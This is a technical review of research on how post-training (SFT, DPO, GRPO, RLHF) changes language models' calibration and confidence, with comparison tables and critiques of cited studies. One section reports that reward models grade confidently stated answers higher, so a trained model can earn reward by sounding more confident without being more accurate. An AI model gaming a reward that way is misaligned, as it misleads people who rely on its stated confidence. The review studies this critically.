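This is the best evidence from released pairs, mainly because both versions saw the same five example questions with answers. The match was imperfect, since the instruct models also received formatting instructions and saw the examples in their chat format. Fifty samples also leave some noise, with a standard error of about 7 points for an answer whose true share is 50%. Noise of this size can't explain why the overconfidence appeared in so many instruct models and so few base models. The more serious doubt is the earlier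 objection that a policy's sampling rates may not be forecasts.

### Counting confident errors

Confident errors are the worst kind for someone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check. Huang and colleagues, who made the argument about DPO's growing margins, counted these errors in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, whose questions were generated from a database of facts about people, places and works, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. Each model gave one answer per question, always picking the most probable token. Its confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and an error counted as confident if this mean was at least 95%.

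The table shows their main results, with base models before the arrow and instruct models after it. The reliability column is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

| Pair | Accuracy | Confident errors | Increase | Confident answers that were right | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
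| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The 10- to 35-fold increases in confident wrong answers overstate the damage, because the number of confident right answers also rose, from 1,406 to 4,996 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example. The error rate among confident answers is a fairer measure. Of the answers above the 95% threshold, about 3% to 4% were wrong with the base models and 11% to 26% with the instruct models. This is still a serious deterioration, because a threshold that was close to accurate before post-training became misleading afterwards.

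Two annotators who did not know which model had produced which answer checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real, so mistakes in grading don't explain the result. Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The larger Qwen3 model made more of them than the smaller one. Many recur when the model answers the question again, so repeated sampling often fails to catch them.

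Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in all five pairs, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE. If the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 72%, compared with about 55% for the base model. Under that assumption, roughly 16 points of its 26-point gap between confidence and accuracy came from higher confidence and 10 from lower accuracy. But lower accuracy explains very little of the rise in confident errors. The instruct model gave only 22% more wrong answers than the base model, while the share of wrong answers that were confident rose from 0.4% to 4.9%.

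The choice of confidence measure is a bigger problem. The geometric mean averages over the probabilities of the tokens, so it doesn't give the probability of the whole answer or estimate the chance that the answer is right. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 80% and is certain of the other four. The model would write this answer 80% of the time, but the geometric mean is 95.6%, so the answer counts as confident. A long name can pass the threshold more easily than a short one, even if the model is equally unsure about both.

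Filler words have the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of Mistral-7B that had gone through SFT only and tended to answer in full sentences. At a 95% threshold, it made 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model, because ordinary variation in wording pulled the average down. At an 80% threshold, the SFT model made 1,473 and the base model 1,341. These counts are therefore only comparable between models that answer in a similar style.

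### Removing the chat format

Post-trained models normally receive each question in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. This format might cause the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so their results couldn't show whether the models were miscalibrated in general or only in the assistant role. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite some evidence that the role matters, from a study in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it.

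Huang and colleagues tested this on three pairs by asking the instruct models the questions again without the chat format. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how much of the increase over the base model remained.

| Pair | Base model | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, no chat format | Increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
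| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Judging by Huang and colleagues' counts, both the changed weights and the format contribute to the overconfidence, in proportions that vary widely between models. Removing the format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. Even without the format, the instruct models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence.

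Even that is uncertain, because the prompts differed in other ways. The paper's text describes the prompts without the chat format as identical to those for the base models, but the prompts printed in its appendix differ. The base models received an instruction to give only the name, followed by two worked examples (the author of *1984* and the capital of France). The instruct models received only the question without the chat format, and the instruction but no examples with it.

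Examples show a model what kind of answer to give and how long to make it, which affects both its accuracy and its average token probability. The difference that remains without the chat format therefore combines the effect of the weights with that of the missing examples, and we can't tell whether the examples would have raised or lowered the count. Giving both versions the base model's prompt would have separated these effects with little extra work. It would also have shown whether post-training made the answers less accurate or whether the instruct models were less accurate only because they had no examples.

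The two tables also give different increases for the two models they share, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, apparently with the same questions and kinds of prompt. The increase for Mistral-7B is 14-fold in the main comparison and 26-fold in the chat-format test, while for Qwen3-8B it is 35-fold and 10-fold. Always picking the most probable token should give nearly the same answers every time, so chance can't account for these differences. The prompts, models or scoring must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

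A separate breakdown by question set makes the disagreement worse. Its counts add up to those in the chat-format test, but its accuracies contradict the main comparison. In the breakdown, post-training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, but in the main comparison it lowered accuracy on the two sets combined from 52.3% to 41.6%.

It is unclear which set of figures is right, but they agree on the direction. In the breakdown, the share of confident answers that were right fell from 99% to 85% for Mistral-7B and from 99% to 92% for Qwen3-8B. The corresponding falls in the main comparison were from 96% to 75% and from 97% to 74%. That confident answers became less reliable is therefore fairly well supported, and it doesn't depend on whether accuracy rose or fell. The claim that confident errors multiply by 10 to 35 times shouldn't carry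 much weight. (The paper goes on to propose a repair that limits how far DPO can push its margins.)

### Entropy on ordinary text

Cao and colleagues found that the text base models generate has higher entropy than the models' log loss on human text. They also made this comparison for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems from their first 128 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind.

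Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and worsened the logarithmic score, as did running the base models at temperatures from 0.95 to 0.8. In Qwen2.5, tuning changed the larger models more, but this pattern did not hold in every family.

In many of these models, instruction tuning brought the entropy closer to the logarithmic score, so calibration improved by this definition. But part of the gap closed because the score got worse. By that score, the tuned model predicts human text less well than the base model, even if its entropy and score now match.

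The result shows that the concentration extends to ordinary prose, where no answer is right or wrong. This suggests that at least some of the concentration doesn't come from better knowledge of the answers. The result doesn't show that instruction-tuned models are worse at answering questions. Developers don't train an assistant to continue Wikipedia articles in the same style, so a higher loss on such text may only reflect a change of style.

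### A null result with images

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three pairs of models that take images and text, before and after fine-tuning on instructions about images, and found no consistent effect. It used the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options in multiple-choice questions. Two of the pairs were versions of LLaVA, and the third was Qwen-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat. The table shows the results on MMBench, a broad test of visual perception and reasoning.

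| Pair | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 54.2% → 74.1% | 44.8% → 75.7% | 0.118 → 0.075 |
| LLaVA-13B | 63.6% → 74.1% | 42.3% → 83.6% | 0.235 → 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.2% → 76.2% | 60.4% → 75.5% | 0.137 → 0.079 |

ECE fell in all three pairs on this question set but often rose on others. Across seven sets, Chen and colleagues found that calibration improved more often than it worsened, and concluded that these changes may not be directly tied to fine-tuning.

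On four of the sets (MMBench, SEED-Bench, BilbaoQA2 and RealworldQA), confidence rose relative to accuracy after fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. ECE doesn't show this pattern because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. It improved in six comparisons and worsened in six. Average confidence was below accuracy in all 12 before fine-tuning and above it in 10 afterwards. LLaVA-13B on MMBench, for example, went from 21 points of underconfidence to almost 10 points of overconfidence, which counts as an improvement in ECE. Fine-tuning therefore pushed these models towards overconfidence, but it often improved their calibration because they started out underconfident.

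The study is also a weak test of what happens to a base model. LLaVA is built on Vicuna, a language model already trained on conversations. The first stage of LLaVA's training left the language model unchanged and trained only a small connecting layer, which converts image features into a form the language model can use. The "before" versions of LLaVA are therefore chat models that have only just been adapted to take images, which may be why their predictions about images were so uncertain. Only the Qwen-VL pair comes close to the other studies' comparison of base and post-trained models.

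Chen and colleagues also checked whether learning to use images changed how models answer text-only questions. On MMLU, the LLaVA models were slightly worse calibrated than the Vicuna models they came from, with an ECE of 0.224 against 0.213 for the smaller size and 0.308 against 0.253 for the larger. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat was slightly better calibrated than the model it came from (0.229 against 0.267). But the three starting models were already chat models and were overconfident by 21 to 27 points. The null result on text therefore shows that further training need not add to existing overconfidence, but it gives little evidence about how that overconfidence arose.

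### Which stage caused the difference

The label "instruct" covers very different kinds of training. The instruct models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested include some trained with SFT only, some also trained with DPO, and others whose developers combined several methods. When the average instruct model is overconfident, the comparison can't show whether imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence.

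Some developers also release the models from intermediate stages, which can help identify the stage that causes a change. Huang and colleagues tested such a series, made by applying Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe, to Llama 3.1 8B. All four models gave answers of about three tokens, so the problem with long replies hardly arises. The last column is again calculated from the other two.

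| Stage | Confident and right, share of all questions | Confident and wrong, share of all questions | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% |

Confident errors increased at every stage and, as Huang and colleagues emphasize, peaked after RLVR. But reliability fell more during SFT and DPO (about 4 points each) than during RLVR (less than 2 points). The fall during SFT may still be compatible with the Zephyr series, in which the SFT model stayed fairly well calibrated, because being right 92% of the time when at least 95% confident is only mild overconfidence. The studies also used different kinds of confidence.

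Even a full series of this kind can't isolate the effect of a training method. Each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so the DPO figures measure the effect of DPO on a model that has already gone through SFT, and the RLVR figures measure the effect of RLVR after both. The training data also change with the method, so the difference between the two Zephyr models could come from the objective, the data or the additional training. To separate these causes, researchers have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time.

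## Training experiments that change one stage at a time

Comparing a base model with its released instruct version shows only the combined effect of everything the developer did. In a training experiment, researchers make copies of one model, train each copy differently and give them all the same test. If two copies differ only in the training method, any difference in their confidence too large to be chance must come from the method.

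These experiments are limited because most use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Most also start from a model that its developer has post-trained, so they measure what further training does to a model that may already be overconfident.

### Removing one step from GRPO

Bereket and Leskovec ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B several times on the same data to predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular trait of a cell. The model output a probability, and the reward was that probability's logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, with the sign set so that higher is better.

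Standard GRPO produced an ECE of 0.292 and an AUROC of 0.69. Removing the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards lowered ECE to 0.036 and raised AUROC to 0.72. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this step, did about as well. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in all four cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour exaggerated forecasts. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and a group of samples contains the forecasts 70%, 80% and 90%. Their scores are close together if the event happens (−0.36, −0.22 and −0.11) and far apart if it doesn't (−1.20, −1.61 and −2.30). The division makes the two spreads equal, which shrinks the heavy penalty for a confident forecast that fails. Without the division, the 70% forecast averages 0.06 above the group's mean reward and the 90% forecast averages 0.09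 below it. With the division, the 70% forecast averages −0.54 and the 90% forecast averages +0.44.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, also omits the division but qualifies this explanation. It shows that the division distorts forecasts unless rewards vary equally under every outcome, and that this distortion can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability between outcomes.

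### GRPO on mathematics problems

GRPO usually rewards correct answers rather than calibrated probabilities. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues tested how this affects a model's confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with thinking mode off, and sampled eight answers to each problem in AIME24, a set from a US mathematics competition. Average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

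Since ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, Ma and colleagues also measured positive calibration error (PCE). It is calculated like ECE, but counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \text{conf}(B_m) > \text{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

Lower is better. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which Ma and colleagues interpret as growing overconfidence. (The text gives these as results for AIME24, but they match the paper's averages over five sets of problems. On AIME24 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.)

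Confidence clearly rose, but it is doubtful that overconfidence did. PCE can't be larger than ECE for the same answers and bins, because it leaves out some of the gaps that ECE includes. Yet after GRPO, the reported PCE is larger than the reported ECE on all five sets. On AIME24, for example, PCE is 0.505 and ECE is 0.370. If the ECE figures are right, PCE on AIME24 was at most 0.370 after training, below the 0.431 before training. The same is true of the other four sets, so overconfidence would have fallen on all five.

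On average, the model also became slightly less overconfident, though its confidence still far exceeded its accuracy. Accuracy on AIME24 rose by 15 points, from 27.5% to 42.5%, while average confidence rose by about 10 points.

The effect on ranking was mixed. AUROC fell on four of the five sets of mathematics problems, but rose on all three test sets in a parallel programming experiment, in one case from 0.66 to 0.79. GRPO pushed token confidence towards 100%, but these results do not show that the model's confidence became less accurate overall.

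### Which errors disappear

Fan examined which errors GRPO removes. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight samples per problem, then sampled 16 answers to each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test set. At temperature 1, the accuracy of a single sample rose from 0.388 to 0.514. At temperature 0.6, the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 samples fell from 0.680 to 0.668. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 tries stayed at 0.836.

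Fan divided the errors of a single sample into four parts, by what would have avoided them. The first is the accuracy gained by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6, and the second is the further gain from a majority vote. The third is the gap between the majority vote and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 tries. The fourth is the problems on which all 16 tries failed.

| Errors of a single sample | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
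|---|---|---|
| Avoided by a lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Avoided by a majority vote | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Right answer appears but loses the vote | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Right answer never appears in 16 tries | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total | 61.2% | 48.6% |

All of the improvement is in the first two rows, which cover errors a model could avoid without knowing the right answer. At temperature 1, the trained model was right 51.4% of the time, almost as often as the untrained model at temperature 0.6 (51.5%). At temperature 0.6, the trained model reached 55.7%. These results fit Fan's proof that rewarding accuracy also rewards concentration.

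The small fall in majority-vote accuracy amounts to six problems out of 500 and may be chance. The lack of any improvement matters more, because a model that had learned to solve new problems should get more majority votes right. On a harder set of competition problems, the share solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

Fan did not report a calibration error for these runs. Before training, the majority answer was right more often than a single sample at the same temperature (68.0% compared with 51.5%), so some of the concentration may have corrected underconfidence, as it can when models reason step by step. But on problems where the majority answer is wrong, further concentration makes the model more consistent in its wrong answer, which can mislead anyone who relies on sampled confidence.

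In two other models, much of the gain came from changes in how they formatted or finished their answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps, mostly because the model stopped repeating the question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 1.0 to 5.5 points because it learned to finish before reaching the length limit. When Fan forced the untrained model to answer at the limit too, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points. ECE can therefore fall after reinforcement learning because of better formatting, even if the model is no better at judging which answers are right.

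### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO or DPO, each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from standard benchmarks. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible labels summed to one. For mathematics and trivia, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes". The table shows averages over seven tests.

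| Model | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was best on all three measures. ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, though Xie and colleagues conclude that both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which could explain most of the change under GRPO (accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8). The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment can't show how GRPO affects a calibrated model.

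GRPO's effect is clearer in the TriviaQA results. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. The table shows the four middle groups, with the average confidence followed by the share of correct answers.

| Group, from lowest to highest confidence | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0% confident, 30% right | 31% confident, 23% right |
| Fifth | 1% confident, 44% right | 46% confident, 44% right |
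| Sixth | 96% confident, 67% right | 64% confident, 64% right |
| Seventh | 100% confident, 79% right | 78% confident, 81% right |

GRPO training included these self-assessments, with a reward of 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" and 0 for an incorrect one. Under this reward, the best policy is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and the model learned almost exactly that. Before this training, it was already 98% confident in a group of answers that were right only 34% of the time. After GRPO, it switched from "No" to "Yes" at roughly the correct point, and its average confidence on TriviaQA fell from 72% to 50%, with an accuracy of 54%. The model was no longer overconfident on average, but it expressed almost no intermediate confidence.

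SFT had an advantage in this comparison. Its examples contained the right label, often as a single token, so its logarithmic score was a proper score for the same probability that the researchers later tested. Ordinary SFT on long replies doesn't have this property. The DPO training was also unusual, because the rejected replies were random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, empty text. The experiment therefore tests the DPO objective but provides little evidence about the effects of human preferences.

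### SFT and GRPO on unfamiliar questions

A model might be calibrated only on the kind of question it was trained on. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, then tested them on CommonsenseQA and another multiple-choice set, OpenBookQA. They repeated the experiment for content moderation, training on 500 examples from an OpenAI dataset and testing on that dataset and XSTest.

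The table gives averages over the three sizes, calculated from the paper's results. Each cell lists the values for the starting model, SFT and GRPO, in that order. The paper reports AUROC only for moderation.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (familiar) | 75.0% / 76.3% / 79.8% | 0.226 / 0.074 / 0.187 | not reported |
| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | 86.3% / 86.9% / 91.1% | 0.123 / 0.046 / 0.077 | not reported |
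| OpenAI Moderation (familiar) | 79.4% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 0.193 / 0.042 / 0.113 | 0.70 / 0.82 / 0.71 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | 79.8% / 83.0% / 84.6% | 0.189 / 0.090 / 0.153 | 0.69 / 0.70 / 0.63 |

GRPO produced more accurate but less well-calibrated models than SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The average AUROCs don't show the large differences between models. On XSTest, the two smaller models scored 0.56 after GRPO, barely better than chance, while the largest scored 0.76.

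Another serious problem for the comparison is that the two methods made the models answer differently: they answered immediately after SFT but reasoned first after GRPO. For the GRPO models, Yaldiz and colleagues used the probability of the final answer token as confidence. Their tests confirm that this probability mostly reflects the reasoning before it. Even before GRPO, it exceeded 99% in about 95% to nearly 100% of sampled replies. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model adopted the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, also with near certainty.

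A fairer comparison would use sampled confidence or apply GRPO to models that answer directly. GRPO also had little room to raise confidence further. If the starting models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on CommonsenseQA was already about 97.5%.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty would improve calibration. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.231, compared with 0.244 without it. A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, so it can't do much for calibration when the starting point is overconfident.

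### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning

SFT improved calibration in both comparisons, but *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that SFT worsens it. Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three base models on general collections of instructions and replies, then tested them on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tulu 3 and 0.038 after OpenHermes. Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.134, 0.096 and 0.071 after the same three collections, and Gemma 2 2B had about 0.34 or 0.35 after each.

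The paper's main table doesn't include the base models, so these figures have no baseline. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) included base models in a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, which tested similar models on translated versions of MMLU. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages, with four options per question, and the harder MMLU-ProX covers 29, with up to ten options. The table shows ECE for the base model, after SFT on OpenHermes, and after SFT on Tulu 3.

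| Model | GlobalMMLU | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 / 0.317 / 0.185 | 0.040 / 0.171 / 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 / 0.053 / 0.066 | 0.150 / 0.132 / 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 / 0.071 / 0.073 | 0.143 / 0.159 / 0.163 |

ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, although accuracy rose in all twelve, so the worse calibration is unlikely to be a side effect of worse answers. Both exceptions were for Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX, where the base model was already poorly calibrated.

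Differences in measurement can't explain why the studies disagree. Huang, Lu and Zeng used the probabilities of multiple-choice options, and Xie and colleagues did the same for four of their seven tests. Both groups included HellaSwag, where SFT lowered the ECE of Xie and colleagues' model from 0.182 to 0.040. Huang, Lu and Zeng's Mistral-7B ended at 0.041 after SFT on OpenHermes and 0.044 after SFT on Tulu 3. The models reached similar calibration errors, even though Xie and colleagues say SFT repairs calibration and Huang, Lu and Zeng say it harms calibration.

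Much of the disagreement comes from the models the studies started with. Xie et al. and Yaldiz et al. began with overconfident post-trained models, whose calibration had a lot of room to improve. The other two studies trained base models, some of which were already well calibrated and had more room to get worse.

The training data also matter. Llama 3 8B's ECE on MMLU was three times as high after fine-tuning on Alpaca as after fine-tuning on OpenHermes. No dataset was best in every test, though. In the multilingual tests, OpenHermes harmed Gemma 2 2B's calibration more than Tulu 3 did. In the studies where SFT helped, the training examples were the same kind of question as the test, with correct labels. The studies that found harm used general replies, which train a model to predict how a teacher would write. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the harm to this mismatch between training and test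 data, and suggest that fine-tuning also makes a model's internal representations less varied.

Training on a different subject is probably not enough by itself to harm calibration, because calibration improved on OpenBookQA and XSTest without any training on them. But these tests had the same format as the training questions, so the best explanation is that SFT calibrates a model for the kind of prediction it is trained on, and may or may not help with other kinds. This is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data.

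None of these studies varied the length of training while keeping everything else the same, so it is still unclear whether length matters. Yaldiz and colleagues made five passes over their 500 examples without harming calibration, so repetition isn't always damaging. To settle the question, researchers could train two copies of a base model for equally long, one on correct labels and the other on general replies, and measure calibration at regular intervals.

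### Reward models that prefer confidence

None of the GRPO or DPO experiments above used human judgments as the reward, so they can't show whether judges encourage overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied this by attaching high or low confidence scores to the same answers and having reward models grade them. The reward models tended to give higher grades to the high-confidence versions, whether or not the answer was good. A language model trained on such grades can get higher rewards by expressing more confidence, without improving its answers.

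Later work supports the view that preference training harms calibration, but it provides less evidence about the bias that Leng and colleagues found. According to Yaldiz and colleagues, a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues showed that RLHF and DPO tend to degrade calibration. That study measured token probabilities, whereas the bias concerns the confidence a model states.

High stated confidence can also have causes other than a biased judge. In the mathematics experiment by Ma and colleagues, GRPO rewarded only right answers. Average stated confidence still rose from about 90% to 95%, assuming the model was overconfident throughout. Accuracy rose more, from 46.4% to 57.4%, so PCE for stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The bias that Leng and colleagues found would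 add to this effect, and it could raise stated confidence even if accuracy didn't improve.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that reinforcement learning did not make confidence less useful at every point in a reply, as would be expected if it simply destroyed information about uncertainty. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with three methods. One copy learned by SFT from correct solutions written by a stronger model, and another learned by GRPO. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and is trained to match the stronger model's probabilities at each token.

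Li and colleagues' confidence score measures how concentrated the model's next-token prediction is by averaging −ln p over the k most likely tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, and the average is high. The score isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy. They test only whether higher scores go with right answers, which they call calibration.

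The researchers tested whether the score for the first token, calculated before the model wrote anything, predicted whether a majority vote would solve the problem. They also had the model write many solutions to each problem, then compared a majority vote among all the solutions with a vote among the 10% with the highest average score. The table shows averages over four sets of problems.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among most confident 10% |
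|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model had the worst score of the four. After reasoning, it was the only trained model for which selecting confident solutions helped. Li and colleagues traced the change through solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The GRPO model's right and wrong solutions began with almost the same confidence, but the right ones had higher confidence once the model had committed to an approach. After distillation, wrong solutions had higher confidence than right ones in the later part of the text.

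The GRPO model's AUROC of 0.320 is below the 0.5 expected from uninformative confidence scores, so the model was usually more confident on problems it would fail than on problems it would solve. Reversing its confidence ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than for any of the other models. This suggests that GRPO reversed the signal rather than erased it, though a user would need a set of problems with known answers to discover this.

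The benefit after reasoning is less certain than the averages suggest. More than half of the 5.4-point gain comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, and accuracy did not improve on AMC 2023. Choosing the single most confident solution gave 56.9% accuracy, slightly worse than an ordinary vote.

This result is compatible with the low or falling AUROC in other GRPO experiments, because Xie et al. and Ma et al. compared answers to different problems, whereas selecting solutions for a vote means comparing answers to the same problem. A GRPO model may be far too confident on hard problems and still be slightly more confident in its right solutions to them than in its wrong ones.

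## Measurements of stated, sampled and token confidence

If post-training makes a model give the same answer nearly every time, its samples no longer show its uncertainty, but its stated confidence still might. Researchers can't easily establish whether it does, because the results depend heavily on how they obtain each kind of confidence.

### One question measured three ways

Suppose researchers ask a chat model who wrote the novel *Solaris* (the figures here are invented). To get a stated confidence, they often ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", using a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The model writes "Guess: Stanisław Lem" and "Probability: 0.95", so its stated confidence is 95%.

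To obtain a token confidence, researchers give the model the same prompt, followed by "Guess:", and look up the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. If "Stan", "isław" and "Lem" have probabilities of 70%, 99% and 98%, their product is 68% and their geometric mean is 88%.

For sampled confidence, they put the question to the model repeatedly. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write the result as

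$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat Y_i = \tilde Y\},$$

where Ỹ is the answer in question, the Ŷ_i are M sampled answers, and the indicator is 1 when the two match. If seven of ten samples name Lem, two name Arkady Strugatsky and one names Isaac Asimov, the sampled confidence is 70%. With so few samples, this estimate has a standard error of about 14 points.

Lem did write *Solaris*, but it takes many questions to show whether 70%, 88% or 95% was the best forecast. The early studies that tried this produced conflicting results.

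### Conflicting results from 2023

Tian and colleagues compared stated with sampled confidence in five chat models trained with RLHF: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. They concluded that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities", which they estimated from ten samples per question because most of the companies didn't release token probabilities. Later papers sometimes mistakenly cite this as a result about token probabilities.

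When the models gave one guess and one probability, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampled confidence in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled confidence. Asking for several guesses lowered the ECE of stated confidence further on some question sets. GPT-4's ECE on science exam questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056 when it listed four guesses with a probability for each.

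The advantage was less clear on a proper score. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each kind of confidence with a fitted temperature and calculated the Brier score. On TriviaQA, sampled confidence then did better for four of the five models. Stated confidence still won for four models on the science questions and for all five on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, then, the main fault of sampled confidence seems to have been that its numbers were too high, which rescaling can correct. (The comparison isn't exact, because the sampling method submitted the most common of ten answers and the stating method submitted a single guess.)

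Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 to state their confidence in their answers. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often than that. Agreement among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, though no method was consistently best.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Tian and colleagues emphasised ECE on factual questions. Xiong and colleagues, whose questions included arithmetic, law and ethics, found that sampling mainly improved the ranking of answers. A model that always states the same confidence can have a low ECE without ranking its answers at all, so the same stated confidences can score well on ECE in one study and badly on ranking in another.

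### The text before the answer

A later study added to the disagreement by finding that token confidence was better than stated confidence for less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed that such comparisons can depend on the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure its token confidence. Some papers don't report what that text was.

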